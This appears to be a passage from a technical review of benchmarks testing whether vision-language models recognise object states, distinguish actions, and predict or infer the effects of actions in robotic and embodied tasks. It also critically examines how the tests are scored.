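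Contrastive models still perform poorly when paired images are nearly identical. In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) point out that the paired images in earlier benchmarks differ in 97% of their pixels on average, which gives a model many clues unrelated to the wording. They used an image generator to alter one thing in a scene, changing about 8% of the pixels. Of their 1,776 pairs, 396 differ in an action, a pose, an object's state or who does what to whom. They tested 22 dual encoders, which have separate image and text encoders like CLIP's, and all scored at or below chance across the full set. They used Winoground's scoring rule, so fixed preferences may again hide some sensitivity. The results are still relevant to robots, whose cameras capture near-identical images from one moment to the next.

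### Whole apples and sliced apples

An object's state is more closely tied to dynamics than a caption's verb is, because actions change states. In *Do Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Encode Object States?*, Newman, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested nine open-source VLMs on recognizing object states. Their dataset, ChangeIt-Frames, has 25,735 frames from 650 online videos, covering 44 kinds of object in 96 states. All the changes are irreversible, such as slicing an apple, frying bacon or melting chocolate. For 1,736 frames, people verified the state and drew a box around the object.

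For each frame, the model chose among ten descriptions. Its choice counted as correct on the object if it named the right object, even in the wrong state, such as "cut apple" for a whole apple. It counted as correct on the state only if it was the exact description. CLIP scored 91.8% on objects and 61.4% on states. Two other contrastive models, OpenCLIP and ALIGN, scored within a point or two of CLIP on both.

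The 61.4% is well above the 10% expected from random choice, but that baseline is too low. The dataset has about two states per object, so a model that recognised every object and guessed its state at random would get the state right about half the time. When CLIP chose the right object, it chose the right state 67% of the time.

In a harder version of the test, Newman and colleagues included false descriptions close to the true one. For a frame of melted chocolate, the options might include "solid chocolate" and "chocolate that is not melted". CLIP's score on states fell to 40.8%, while its score on objects stayed above 92%. Part of this drop is expected because more of the ten options now name the right object. Some of it may also reflect difficulty with the word "not" rather than with recognizing states.

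They then tried several remedies on the frames that people had checked. The scores are percentages of states identified correctly:

| Model and input | Ordinary options | Close options |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.5 | 46.3 |
| CLIP, image cropped to the object | 64.2 | 46.5 |
| FLAVA | 61.4 | 62.0 |
| FLAVA, image cropped to the object | 64.3 | 68.6 |
| OpenCLIP, larger version | 71.0 | 49.4 |
| SigLIP | 79.1 | 57.2 |
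| LLaVA-NeXT with Mistral-7B | 76.7 | 65.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Llama-8B | 57.9 | 43.0 |
| PaliGemma | 71.6 | 24.2 |

Cropping tested whether a model detects "sliced" and "apple" somewhere in the picture without connecting the two. On artificial scenes of coloured shapes, where the model must tell a red cube and blue sphere from a blue cube and red sphere, giving CLIP each object separately raised its score from 7% to 94% on one set of images. Cropping did not improve CLIP's recognition of states, so its difficulty was evidently not in locating the apple. FLAVA, which works with patches of the image instead of a single summary, did improve with cropping. It was also the least affected by similar answer options among the models that compare vectors.

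Scale and better training helped more, as SigLIP's scores show, but no remedy brought accuracy on states close to accuracy on objects. Adding a language model had mixed results. Two versions of LLaVA-NeXT that differ only in their language model scored 19 points apart on the ordinary options, so processing the options must matter as well as seeing the apple. Newman and colleagues also tested PhysVLM, which its developers had fine-tuned on labels of physical properties. It got only 33.8% of states right on the full dataset, perhaps because its fine-tuning images looked so different from those in the dataset.

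In two-dimensional plots of CLIP's vectors, descriptions clustered by object, with "raw bacon" next to "fried bacon", and the images of raw and fried bacon did not separate either. But reducing hundreds of dimensions to two could easily hide a small, consistent difference between raw and fried.

*STATUS Bench* (Ukai, Kurita and Inoue, 2025) found signs that VLMs often do encode the differences between an object's states. It uses 404 pairs of frames from first-person videos, each pair showing one object before and after a change, such as a cabinet closed and then open. The model had to choose the right description for each frame, the right frame for each description, and the change that had happened between the two frames. The third task is a simple form of action inference. GPT-4o did best of the eight VLMs, scoring 64.1%, 71.5% and 61.4% on the three tasks when each question had two options.

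A stricter score counted a pair as passed only if all five answers about it were right, including one that identified the change from four options. Guessing would score 1.6%. GPT-4o scored 10.9% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 6.2%, while the six open models ranged from 0.25% to 5.5%. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL, the best of the six, on 13 million descriptions of states and changes raised its score only to 7.2%. GPT-4o passed 15.8% of the pairs with an obvious difference and 3.2% of those with a slight one.

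In 92.7% of the errors in choosing descriptions and frames, the model gave the same letter for both questions, for example answering "B: an open cabinet" for the closed cabinet as well. Ukai and colleagues ignored the letters and checked which of the two frames made the model more inclined to answer "A". Under this rule, the model described both frames correctly in 73.8% of pairs. They conclude that the information reached the model's last layer in that share of cases. But random guessing would succeed half the time under the same rule, so the model may have distinguished only about half of the pairs.

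That result resembles the one on Winoground, where fixed preferences hid part of what the models had encoded. It also means that a model can score low on a state probe either because the vectors do not contain the state or because the model fails to use it when it answers. All eight models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores do not measure the VLMs of late 2026, and it is still unknown how far this gap has narrowed since.

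### Videos that run backwards

A photograph of a book in mid-air or a half-open drawer does not show which way the object is moving, but a video normally does. In *PAXION*, Wang, Blume and colleagues (2023) tested InternVideo, CLIP-ViP and Singularity, three models trained on video clips with text. If the weakness came only from training on still images, these models should have done well.

The benchmark, ActionBench, uses clips from two collections. Ego4D contains first-person recordings, and Something-Something v2 contains short clips with captions such as "Book falling like a rock". There are three tests:

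- **Action antonym:** the model sees the clip and chooses between the true caption and one with the opposite verb, "Book rising like a rock".
- **Reversed video:** the model gets the true caption and chooses between the clip and the same clip played backwards.
- **Replaced object:** the model chooses between the true caption and one that names a different object, such as a cellphone.

The replaced-object test is a control for whether the models can handle this kind of footage at all. All three models did far better on objects than on actions. InternVideo, for example, confidently identified the book but couldn't determine which way it was moving. On the two action tests, nearly every score was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The main exception was CLIP-ViP's 70.2% on the antonym test with Something-Something clips.

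Wang and colleagues then tried to add the missing knowledge. They left each model unchanged and attached a small network, with at most 1.6% as many parameters, to process its video vectors. They first trained this network on clips from the two collections with the usual contrastive loss for matching clips to captions, then repeated the training with two further losses. One adds the caption with the opposite verb to the false captions that the model must reject. The other requires the model to tell a clip from its reversal, and applies only to clips whose two halves look different, because some actions, such as wiping a table, look much the same in either direction.

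They describe these losses as a relaxed form of dynamics modelling. A standard forward model would predict the next frame, but in everyday footage the camera and background also move, so most of the prediction error would be unrelated to the action. Choosing between two orders of the same frames avoids this problem.

The results below average the two collections. The row for people comes from the researchers' own answers to 50 questions for each test.

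| Model | Test | Original model | Trained on the clips, matching loss only | Same clips, with the two added losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVideo | Antonym | 55% | 68% | 90% |
| | Reversal | 47% | 67% | 81% |
| CLIP-ViP | Antonym | 60% | 67% | 89% |
| | Reversal | 54% | 52% | 61% |
| Singularity | Antonym | 48% | 62% | 83% |
| | Reversal | 50% | 49% | 64% |
| People | Antonym / reversal | 94% / 84% | | |

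The last column somewhat overstates the benefit of the remedy, because the added losses train the network on the same two tasks that the benchmark contains. A better test is to have the model match clips to 18 kinds of action, such as something approaching or moving away, with the object names removed. For this test, Wang and colleagues added a second small network that combines the new vectors with the original ones, so that the model keeps its knowledge of objects. InternVideo's accuracy was 11.2% in its original form, 42.5% after training with the matching loss alone and 51.2% with the full method. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on suitable clips, and the new losses added about nine points.

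The new knowledge also transferred poorly. On Moments in Time, a collection of quite different videos, the full method scored 21.6%, slightly below the unmodified InternVideo's 23.3%. Without the second network, it scored 4.3%. Averaging in the original model's predictions raised the method's score to 23.9%, a negligible gain over the original model alone.

### Still images or the matching objective?

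These experiments suggest that still images alone don't explain the weakness. All three video models had been trained on moving images, and they still could not reliably tell falling from rising. Wang and colleagues also kept the clips the same while changing the loss, which is the cleanest comparison available. Averaged over all the action tests, the added losses raised each model's score by 16 to 18 points. Training on the clips with the plain matching loss raised InternVideo's score by 16 points, but Singularity's by only 6 and CLIP-ViP's by 2. NegCLIP supports the same conclusion, since it improved on relations without any moving images.

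The problem comes from combining a matching task with false captions that are too easy to rule out, rather than from the contrastive formula alone. The antonym loss and NegCLIP both keep that formula and change only the false captions. When "book rising" is among the options, a model can no longer find the right caption just by recognising the book. Developers could in principle fix the problem by changing the data, the loss or both.

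A model also needs motion to tell an action from its reverse when a single frame fits both, whichever false captions are used. The reversal scores suggest a related limit. CLIP-ViP, adapted from an image-text model, reached only 61% even with a loss designed for the task. Because CLIP-ViP itself stayed fixed, the attached network could use only the information about frame order already in its vectors, and there may not have been much. InternVideo's vectors apparently contained more, since its reversal score rose by 20 points with the plain matching loss.

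ActionBench covers only part of the debate about robots. Wang and colleagues did not test VLMs that generate text, such as Qwen3-VL. Their benchmark also shows the model the whole event, so a model could score 100% by recognising that a book fell, without being able to predict from the first frame alone what would happen if somebody nudged the book off the shelf.

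## Can vision-language models predict what an action will do?

To test prediction, researchers have to withhold the outcome. In four studies that did this with models released up to 2025, VLMs mostly did a little better than guessing and far worse than people. Three of the studies also tested action inference, and most models did better at that. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers wrote the questions.

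### Choosing the picture of the outcome

*Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* introduced WM-ABench, a benchmark of more than 100,000 questions with images from simulators. Its perception questions are about what the images show, such as which of two objects is larger or which started moving first. In a typical prediction question, the model sees a starting scene, reads what a robot or car does next, and picks the resulting scene from four images.

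Everything depends on the three wrong images. A model could reject a picture of some other kitchen without knowing anything about actions. The benchmark's developers therefore simulated outcomes that differ from the true one in a single cause. If the true transition goes from $s$ to $s'$ by the action $a$, they either kept the start and changed the action, or kept the action and changed the start:

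$$(s, a) \to s' \qquad\quad (s, \tilde a) \to \text{wrong image} \qquad\quad (\tilde s, a) \to \text{wrong image}$$

Suppose a cube sits in the middle of a table and a robot arm pushes it to the left. One wrong image might show the cube on the right, because in that simulation the arm pushed it the other way. Another might show it on the floor, because in that simulation it started near the left edge. Every image contains the same arm, table and cube, so listing the objects doesn't help identify the correct one.

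Qwen2-VL, with 72 billion parameters, had the highest averages of the models tested on the full benchmark, at 67.7% on perception and 47.5% on prediction. Guessing would score about 32% on perception, where questions often have only two or three options, and 25% on prediction, but this difference explains little of the gap. Qwen2-VL got about half of the way from guessing to a perfect score on perception, and less than a third of the way on prediction. People, averaged the same way, scored 93% and 90%, so the prediction questions were only slightly harder for them.

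The averages hide enormous differences between actions. These are scores, in per cent, for a robot arm in ManiSkill, one of the simulators:

| Action | Qwen2-VL | GPT-4o | OpenAI o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 95.3 | 83.9 | 80 | 87 | 100 |
| Lift with one arm | 91.9 | 71.2 | 83 | 76 | 100 |
| Lift with two arms | 41.8 | 35.6 | 37 | 57 | 100 |
| Push | 20.0 | 30.3 | 50 | 44 | 100 |

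(The paper's text gives 57% as the highest score for lifting, but that figure belongs to the two-armed task.)

The same model that almost always picks the right picture of a dropped object does worse than chance when the object is pushed. The developers conclude that VLMs can't reliably predict cause and effect. A more specific explanation is that the words "lift" and "drop" nearly describe the result. A lifted object is in the air, so a model with good static alignment can pick the picture that best fits "lifted". A pushed object is still on the table, perhaps a hand's width from where it was, and several of the pictures fit "pushed" equally well, so the model has to predict where the push would send the object.

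The results for the dropping task in another simulator, Physion, fit this explanation. The model sees a few successive frames and must pick the next one, with no verb to match against the options. Qwen2-VL scored only 59.2%. The results for two-armed lifting fit less well, unless the wrong images in that task also show a raised object.

High scores in a simulator may not transfer to real recordings either. The developers rebuilt eight of their tasks from such recordings, with about 50 questions each. Qwen2-VL scored 80% on dropping but only 53% on one-armed lifting, 39 points below its simulator score of 91.9%. The samples are small, and Qwen2.5-VL fell by only nine points on lifting, but the results are a reason not to treat Qwen2-VL's simulator score as evidence that it knows how lifting works.

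A model can also fail at prediction because it misread the starting scene. The developers tried to exclude this for collisions, slides and drops by removing the cases in which any model had wrongly answered whether something was moving or what colour or shape it was, about 30% of the total. Accuracy changed by between −1 and +4 points, and they conclude that the models lack the physical knowledge to simulate the interaction.

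This filter is too weak to support that conclusion on its own. The result of a collision depends on speed and direction, which the three questions don't cover, and the models were poor at judging motion. GPT-4o picked the faster of two objects 24% of the time in one simulator and 45% in another, compared with 33% for guessing. Models also tended to judge blue objects to be faster than green ones. A model that misjudges speed would predict the wrong result for a collision even if it understood physics perfectly.

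### Putting the steps of a task in order

In *ENACT*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested longer sequences. They started from recordings of a simulated robot doing 29 household activities, seen through the robot's own camera. They kept only the frames where something nameable had changed, such as a previously empty hand now holding a drill. They described in words the change from each frame to the next, and treated that description as the action.

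A question of length 4 has four frames and three actions. In the forward version, the model gets the first frame and the actions in order, and must sort the other three frames, which are shuffled. In the inverse version, it gets the frames in order and must sort the shuffled actions.

A made-up forward question starts with a closed drawer and lists three actions: the drawer becomes open, the right hand grasps the spoon inside, and the spoon is now on the counter and the hand is empty. Frame A shows the spoon on the counter, frame B shows the open drawer with the spoon still in it, and frame C shows the spoon in the robot's hand. The correct order is B, C, A. Suppose the model answers B, A, C.

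This answer scores zero on task accuracy, the strict measure. Pairwise accuracy checks each step separately. The step from the closed drawer to B matches the first action. In the step from B to A, the spoon ends up on the counter, but the action was to grasp it. In the step from A to C, the hand grasps the spoon, but the action was to put it down. One of the three steps is right, so the answer scores 33%. A checking program accepts any order that is consistent with the actions.

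Many models got almost no long sequences entirely right, so Wang and colleagues concentrate on pairwise accuracy:

| | Version | Length 3 | Length 6 | Length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Forward | 84.6% | 64.2% | 46.9% |
| | Inverse | 86.3% | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Forward | 86.1% | 60.8% | 37.0% |
| | Inverse | 87.9% | 70.0% | 56.6% |
| People | Forward | 93.6% | 93.9% | 95.1% |
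| | Inverse | 92.1% | 94.3% | 96.3% |

Part of the models' decline comes from how the task is scored. At length 3 there are only two frames to sort, so a random order is right half the time. At length 10 there are nine, and a random order gets about 2.5% of the steps right if each step fits just one pair of frames. On a scale where 0% is random guessing and 100% is a perfect score, GPT-5 falls from about 69% to 46%, a smaller drop than in its raw scores. A single mistake can also affect several steps, since swapping two neighbouring frames can make three steps wrong. But people do as well at length 10 as at length 3, so the long questions are answerable.

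It is less clear what the forward version measures, because the "action" already states the outcome. A model that reads "the drawer becomes open" doesn't need to know what happens when somebody pulls a drawer. It has to find the picture in which the drawer is open and keep track of everything else that has changed. If a spoon had jammed the drawer, the description would have said so, or there would have been no change to describe.

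A low score therefore mainly indicates that the model fails to track changes across similar pictures. That is a weakness for a robot, and it fits the earlier finding that contrastive models struggle with nearly identical images. But even a perfect score would not show that the model could predict what a push will do.

Two other results from the same study suggest that some of the errors come from the training data. Models did better on changes made by the right hand than on changes made by the left, and GPT-5 mini did significantly worse when the simulated camera had a viewpoint or lens unlike human vision. Most people are right-handed and take most photographs from about eye height, so a model trained on ordinary pictures could easily acquire both biases.

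### From "put the lemon on the plate" to seven numbers

WM-ABench and ENACT describe actions in everyday words, but a robot arm needs numbers. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActionEQA*, wanted to find out where along the way from words to numbers a VLM's understanding gives out. They used real robot recordings and described each movement at three levels:

- **High level:** the goal, such as "put the lemon on the plate".
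- **Middle level:** the direction of movement in words, such as "move along positive X direction, rotate clockwise around Z-axis".
- **Low level:** a list of seven numbers that gives the change in the gripper's position along three axes, its rotation about three axes, and how far it opens or closes.

Each level has questions on forward prediction and on action inference, with four pictures or four actions to choose from. Of 34 VLMs, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score, 58.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second with 46.9%, and people scored 95.6%.

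Scores dropped from the high level to the middle level, then rose at the low level, even though the actions there were the most technical. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70.4% at the high level, 43.4% at the middle level and 61.5% at the low level, and the other models showed the same dip on average. Bao and colleagues attribute the dip to the difficulty of connecting phrases about axes to three-dimensional space. Rotations caused the most errors, and opening or closing the gripper caused the fewest.

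Before accepting that explanation, it is worth looking at how they made the wrong answers for low-level action inference. They edited the true list of numbers. In one of their examples, the four options are:

| Part of the command | True command | Reversed | Main movement removed | Numbers on the wrong axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement along X | −0.21 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Movement along Y | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
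| Movement along Z | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Rotation about X | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Rotation about Y | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Rotation about Z | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | −0.21 |
| Gripper | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A careful reader can solve this without any pictures, because only the true command can be turned into each of the other three with a single edit. It differs by one number from the option with the main movement removed and by two from the reversed option, and its −0.21 also appears in the shuffled option. A model that is good at spotting patterns in text could do the same, even if it knows nothing about robot arms.

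An obvious check is to give the models the options without the pictures and see how far above 25% they score. The main results include no such run. The scores themselves give some reason for suspicion, though. Averaged over the collections of recordings in the benchmark, two of the models scored as follows:

| Level | Gemini 2.5 Pro, prediction | Gemini 2.5 Pro, inference | Claude Opus 4, prediction | Claude Opus 4, inference |
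|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 65.7% | 75.1% | 38.0% | 51.2% |
| Middle | 43.4% | 43.5% | 32.0% | 26.7% |
| Low | 50.4% | 72.6% | 32.7% | 73.1% |

Claude Opus 4 scores far below Gemini on almost everything, and it names the everyday goal of a movement only half the time. Yet it identifies the exact motor command 73% of the time, slightly more often than Gemini. When the low-level options are pictures, its accuracy falls to 33%. A model that could work out a command's seven numbers from two photographs would probably also notice that the robot had put a lemon on a plate, so Claude may be guessing from the options. GPT-4.1 scored only about 35% on the motor-command questions, so not every model seems to do this.

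If that is right, much of the dip at the middle level is also an artefact. On prediction alone, where the options are pictures, the 34 models average about 29% at the middle level and 32% at the low level, compared with 25% for guessing. A simpler description is that the models could often follow goals stated in plain words but could make very little use of directions of movement, whether given in words or in numbers.

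Bao and colleagues also sorted a sample of Gemini's errors by cause. At the high level, 59% came from misreading a picture. In one case, a chocolate bar that had been hidden behind something came into view, and Gemini wrongly inferred that the robot had put it there. In another, it mistook a shadow for the wet mark left by a sponge. At the low level, 56% came from faulty reasoning about space or physics. Sorting errors this way involves judgement, but it suggests that reading pictures more accurately would fix only part of the problem.

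### Drawing the next frame

The three benchmarks so far give models ready-made answers to choose from. Qiu and colleagues removed that help for VLMs that can produce images as well as text, which can try to draw the result of an action themselves.

The first test measured whether nine VLMs assign a higher probability to a real sequence of picture, action and next picture than to an altered version. The altered versions had a random action, a random final picture, the first picture repeated as the last, or the two pictures swapped. A model that could predict the effects of actions should have preferred the real sequence nearly every time, but most preference rates were close to 50%. When the models were scored on predicting the action, the highest rate against random actions was about 60%, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

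Two models, Chameleon-7B and Liquid-8B, then generated the next frame. Ordinary measures of image similarity are misleading here because most of the picture stays the same, so a model can score well by returning the first frame unchanged. Qiu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rate whether the requested change had happened and whether the rest of the scene had stayed the same, and took the lower rating as the score. SmartEdit, a specialised image editor, averaged 3.41.

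| Model | Without training for the task | After training on labelled pairs | After adding automatically labelled video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.17 | 3.26 | 3.67 |
| Liquid-8B | 0.84 | 4.04 | 4.32 |

Without training, the models failed almost completely at predicting what an action would do, and they also failed at naming the action between two pictures. Chameleon's descriptions of the action scored 0.05 on a measure of similarity in meaning to the true ones. The score rose to 0.45 after a moderate amount of training on examples from image-editing data and first-person cooking videos. Inferring an action is plausibly easier to learn than predicting its effect, but a text-similarity score of 0.45 can't be compared directly with a judge's rating of 3.26.

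Qiu and colleagues then used the easier skill to train the harder one, with the trained action-namer supplying the record of actions that video lacks. From about 45 hours of video of people doing things, they picked pairs of frames with a lot of motion between them. The action-namer generated a description for each pair, and they kept the pairs where its confidence was highest. They then trained the drawing model on these pairs as if a person had labelled them, which produced the results in the last column of the table.

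That training gave more weight to the parts of the picture that had changed. Without this weighting, a model can reduce its loss a good deal by copying the background and ignoring the action. With it, the judge's rating of Chameleon for making the change rose from 3.37 to 3.71, but the model did slightly more damage to the rest of the scene.

Adding the extra video raised Chameleon's average by 13% and Liquid's by 7% over training on the labelled pairs alone. Chameleon improved a lot on household activities and ordinary image edits, but got slightly worse on short clips of people handling objects and on spatial arrangements. In the version published in 2026, Qiu and colleagues report a 15% advantage over specialised image editors on the subsets with real-world pictures.

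The action-namer can also help without further training. The drawing model produces several candidate pictures $s'_1, \dots, s'_N$, and the action-namer picks the one from which the requested action is easiest to recognise:

$$\hat{s}' = s'_k, \qquad k = \arg\max_i \; p(a \mid s, s'_i)$$

The improvement was comparable to that from the extra video.

### Why is naming the action easier?

Several explanations are available for the advantage of action inference, and they have different implications for the argument about image-text pretraining.

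The interpretation most favourable to that argument is that VLMs have been trained on something very like action inference, since "somebody opened the drawer" is a caption for two pictures instead of one. They have had no such training in producing a new picture from words and a picture. Wang and colleagues offer a similar interpretation, contrasting reasoning in text about the past with visual simulation of the future.

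But inference would be easier even for a model whose training favoured neither direction. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$p(a \mid s, s') = \frac{p(s' \mid s, a)\, p(a \mid s)}{\sum_b p(s' \mid s, b)\, p(b \mid s)}$$

The sum runs over every action $b$ that might have been taken. To name the action, a model only needs to pick the one that makes the observed result most likely, even if its estimates of how likely the result was are badly wrong.

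Suppose that pushing the half-open drawer in the kitchen example from the start jams it because of the spoon 90% of the time, but the model assigns a 10% probability to a jam and 90% to the drawer shutting. It also assigns equal prior probabilities to three actions (pushing the drawer, pulling it and lifting the spoon), and a 1% probability to the same jam after either of the other two. Given an image of the jammed drawer, the model calculates the probability of a push as $0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01 + 0.01)$, or 83%, and identifies the action correctly. But when asked for the result of a push, it predicts that the drawer will shut, which is wrong 90% of the time.

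So good action inference is weak evidence that a model can predict the effects of actions. It is also risky to use an action-namer to choose between candidate pictures. In the example, the push jams the drawer, but a neatly shut drawer is an even clearer sign of a push, so the action-namer would give the wrong picture a higher score. Labelling real video is safer here. If the drawer jams in the video, the drawing model trains on a jammed drawer, and the action-namer only has to supply the word "push".

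Simpler causes also contribute. In ActionEQA, the low-level answer options may reveal the correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 10.5 points higher on inference than on prediction overall, but the gap is about 9 points at the high level, zero at the middle level and 22 at the low level, so roughly two thirds of it comes from the low-level questions. The average gap across all 34 models is only 4.3 points. The high-level gap is harder to dismiss because the wrong options there are different everyday actions that people had checked.

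Even there, the two tasks provide different evidence. In action inference, the model can see what happened, and a better view helps. When Bao and colleagues replaced an outside camera with one on the robot's wrist, the average high-level score of six models rose from 57% to 80% for inference, but only from 43% to 55% for prediction. Extra cameras also tended to help inference, but their effects on prediction were mixed.

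ENACT looks like the fairest comparison, because the forward and inverse versions of a question contain the same frames and sentences, and neither requires the model to draw anything. They differ only in that the forward version shuffles the frames and the inverse version shuffles the sentences. The forward version still requires a larger search. When ten frames are in order, there are nine neighbouring pairs to compare. When all but the first are shuffled, any of the nine could follow the first frame or any of the others, which makes 81 possible pairs. At length 3, the numbers are 2 and 4. This widening gap would explain why GPT-5's advantage on the inverse version grows from under 2 points at length 3 to over 8 at length 10, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 2 to 20.

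The advantage is not quite universal, either. Idefics3, an older model with 8 billion parameters, scored higher on the forward version at every length. People did about equally well on the two versions.

A cleaner test would ask the model to describe the outcome in words. In all four studies, the model has to choose, sort or draw pictures to show what it predicts, so it might fail because it compares pictures poorly, even if it can predict the result. If a VLM shown the half-open drawer could write "the spoon will catch on the counter", it would have predicted the outcome, even if it sorted photographs of the event badly. If it could not write that either, the usual explanation would look much stronger.

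### How quickly scores were rising

WM-ABench gives some idea of the pace of improvement, because its developers added several newer models in 2025. Grouping the prediction tasks by kind and averaging them gives these scores, with guessing at 25%:

| Kind of prediction | Qwen2-VL (2024) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | OpenAI o3 (2025) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action or physical event | 58% | 70% | 75% | 98% |
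| Several actions in a row | 45% | 57% | 51% | 83% |
| Two influences at once | 39% | 47% | 36% | 91% |

Predictions of single steps improved most. In a driving simulator, o3 correctly predicted where a car would end up 85% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-4o. On sliding objects, the best score rose from 52% to 78%. Predictions for sequences of actions also improved. On a robot's route through a house in several moves, the best score rose from 44% to 67%, though people scored 90%. When two influences acted at once, such as two balls hitting a third, the best score only went from 40% to 42%, well within the error of a test with 100 questions. The developers say that the more advanced tasks showed little progress, which is fair for two influences at once but understates the progress on sequences of actions.

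These gains came within about a year, and nobody had trained the newer models specifically on robots to achieve them. This suggests that the low scores of 2024 did not reflect a fixed limit on what a VLM can learn. The newest models in the four studies date from 2025, so the results don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 predict the effects of actions. If progress has continued at the same pace, models will probably approach human scores first on single steps and last on problems where several forces act at once.

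## What do vision-language models rely on in embodied tasks they were not trained for?

A model can often choose a good action in an embodied task without predicting what the action will do. If it is told to pick up a mug, it can rely on the fact that people usually hold mugs by the handle. This stops working when the instruction is unusual, such as sliding the mug aside with the back of the hand. If the model still reaches for the handle, it has an object prior, meaning that it applies its expectation about what people do with an object regardless of the instruction.

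Image-text pretraining could easily produce object priors, because photographs mostly show people using things in the ordinary way. But a robot could grab a mug's handle instead of nudging the mug for other reasons. It might misjudge where the mug is, or fail to predict that a nudge would move it. The cause could also be the interface, if the available commands include "grasp" but no command for nudging.

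### How to test for an object prior

The most direct test keeps the scene fixed, changes the instruction and checks whether the action changes. If a model's choices came entirely from an object prior, then for every instruction $\ell$ and observation $o$,

$$\pi(a \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o).$$

A test of whether a robot follows instructions has to use instructions that are possible in the scene. It should score which object the robot reaches for, so that clumsy movement isn't counted as a failure to follow the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) describes such a benchmark for vision-language-action models (VLAs). It keeps the layouts of a standard set of simulated tasks, gives new instructions and records whether the gripper touches the named object.

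A robot may also fail to follow an unusual instruction because it is harder to carry out, so the test needs a control. The tester could replace the mug with an unfamiliar object that has a similar loop on its side. If the robot grabs the loop 40% of the time on the mug and 5% of the time on the unfamiliar object, the model's prior about mugs accounts for about 35 percentage points.

Even a model that passes may not be using the picture properly. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports that some VLAs change their movement with the instruction but head for the place where the named object stood during training, even when another object is there now. A full test therefore also moves the object while keeping the instruction the same.

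Both of those studies concern policies trained on robot demonstrations, and that training can itself create habits. Tests that keep the scene fixed and change the instruction seem to be rare for VLMs without robot training. *AffordVLA* (2026) includes a small one, using a component that marks which part of an object to act on, a task it was not trained for. On pictures of bicycles, cups and knives, the component marked different parts when the instruction changed. This is limited evidence against a fixed prior for each object, because the test covers only a handful of pictures and gives no failure rate, and marking a region is easier than acting on it.

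### One scene, seven robots

The closest study to a quantitative fixed-scene test varies the robot's body instead of the instruction. In *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies*, Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez (2026) showed GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 pictures of 100 everyday objects. Each prompt described a robot, and the model had to list the objects it saw and what that robot could do with them. One robot was a humanoid with "the same capabilities as a human". The other six were small wheeled cylinders that could each do one thing, such as scoop, push or cut.

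For the humanoid, the models suggested throwing the tennis ball and squeezing the stuffed animal, but often left out pushing them. The researchers' answer key included pushing but not throwing, so the models scored poorly. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Claude got 0.53, GPT-5 0.51 and Gemini 0.36. But throwing a tennis ball is a good answer for a robot with human abilities. The result shows which actions the models associate with these objects when they aren't given a task, so it isn't evidence that they would throw the ball if told to push it.

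When the prompt described the robot as a cylinder with a pushing mechanism, the models suggested far fewer ordinary human actions and were better at identifying pushable objects. If the models had strongly associated objects with human actions, a sentence about the robot's body would have changed their answers less. In a brief further trial, adding a simple task description raised the scores for these robots by another 0.03 to 0.1.

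The models did worse when a task limited what a robot could do. The cutting robot could cut only paper, plastic or wood, yet the models had it cutting golf balls, screwdrivers and paint pots. Jones and colleagues suggest that this reflects a poor understanding of materials. Some of those answers may follow from a literal reading of the rule, since golf balls have plastic covers and many screwdrivers have plastic handles.

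The lifting robot is a better case. It could lift objects only by getting underneath them, so it couldn't lift anything lying on the floor. Claude and GPT-5 often listed objects on the floor as liftable, while Gemini mostly avoided this mistake. The error could come from an object prior, because a person can lift a ball off the floor, or from a failure to work out where a half-metre cylinder would have to go. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Only one object in the dataset was liftable, so the models had little chance to get credit for a correct "yes".

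All three models also did better on food and sports equipment than on construction items. This could be because they rely on objects' familiar uses, or because they recognised fewer of the construction items.

### Doing household tasks without seeing

If a model chooses actions based on how objects look, removing the images should ruin its performance. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *EmbodiedBench*, a test of 19 VLMs on 1,128 simulated tasks. In two of the four environments, the model gives high-level commands, such as "find an apple" or "pick up the book", and the simulator handles the movement. In the navigation environment, the model moves and turns by set amounts. In the manipulation environment, it writes seven numbers that set the position, rotation and grip of a robot arm.

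The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

| Model | Household tasks (ALFRED) | Household tasks (Habitat) | Navigation | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0 | 68.0 | 44.7 | 25.4 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 59.0 | 57.7 | 28.9 |
| GPT-4o without images | 58.0 | 56.0 | 17.4 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.0 | 32.7 | 32.8 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o mini without images | 31.3 | 36.7 | 8.3 | 6.6 |

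On the household tasks, GPT-4o did about as well without images as with them, and GPT-4o mini did better without them. The prompt lists every valid command, so it reveals which objects exist, and when a command fails, the simulator returns the reason in text. A model can then work through "put a book on the desk" much as it would continue a written recipe. It follows the instruction without needing to see the objects, which is close to the opposite of relying on an object prior.

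Images mattered much more for the low-level tasks. Without them, GPT-4o lost 70% of its navigation score and 44% of its manipulation score. It presumably kept some ability to manipulate objects because the prompt also includes their estimated positions, so a model can send the arm to the right coordinates without an image.

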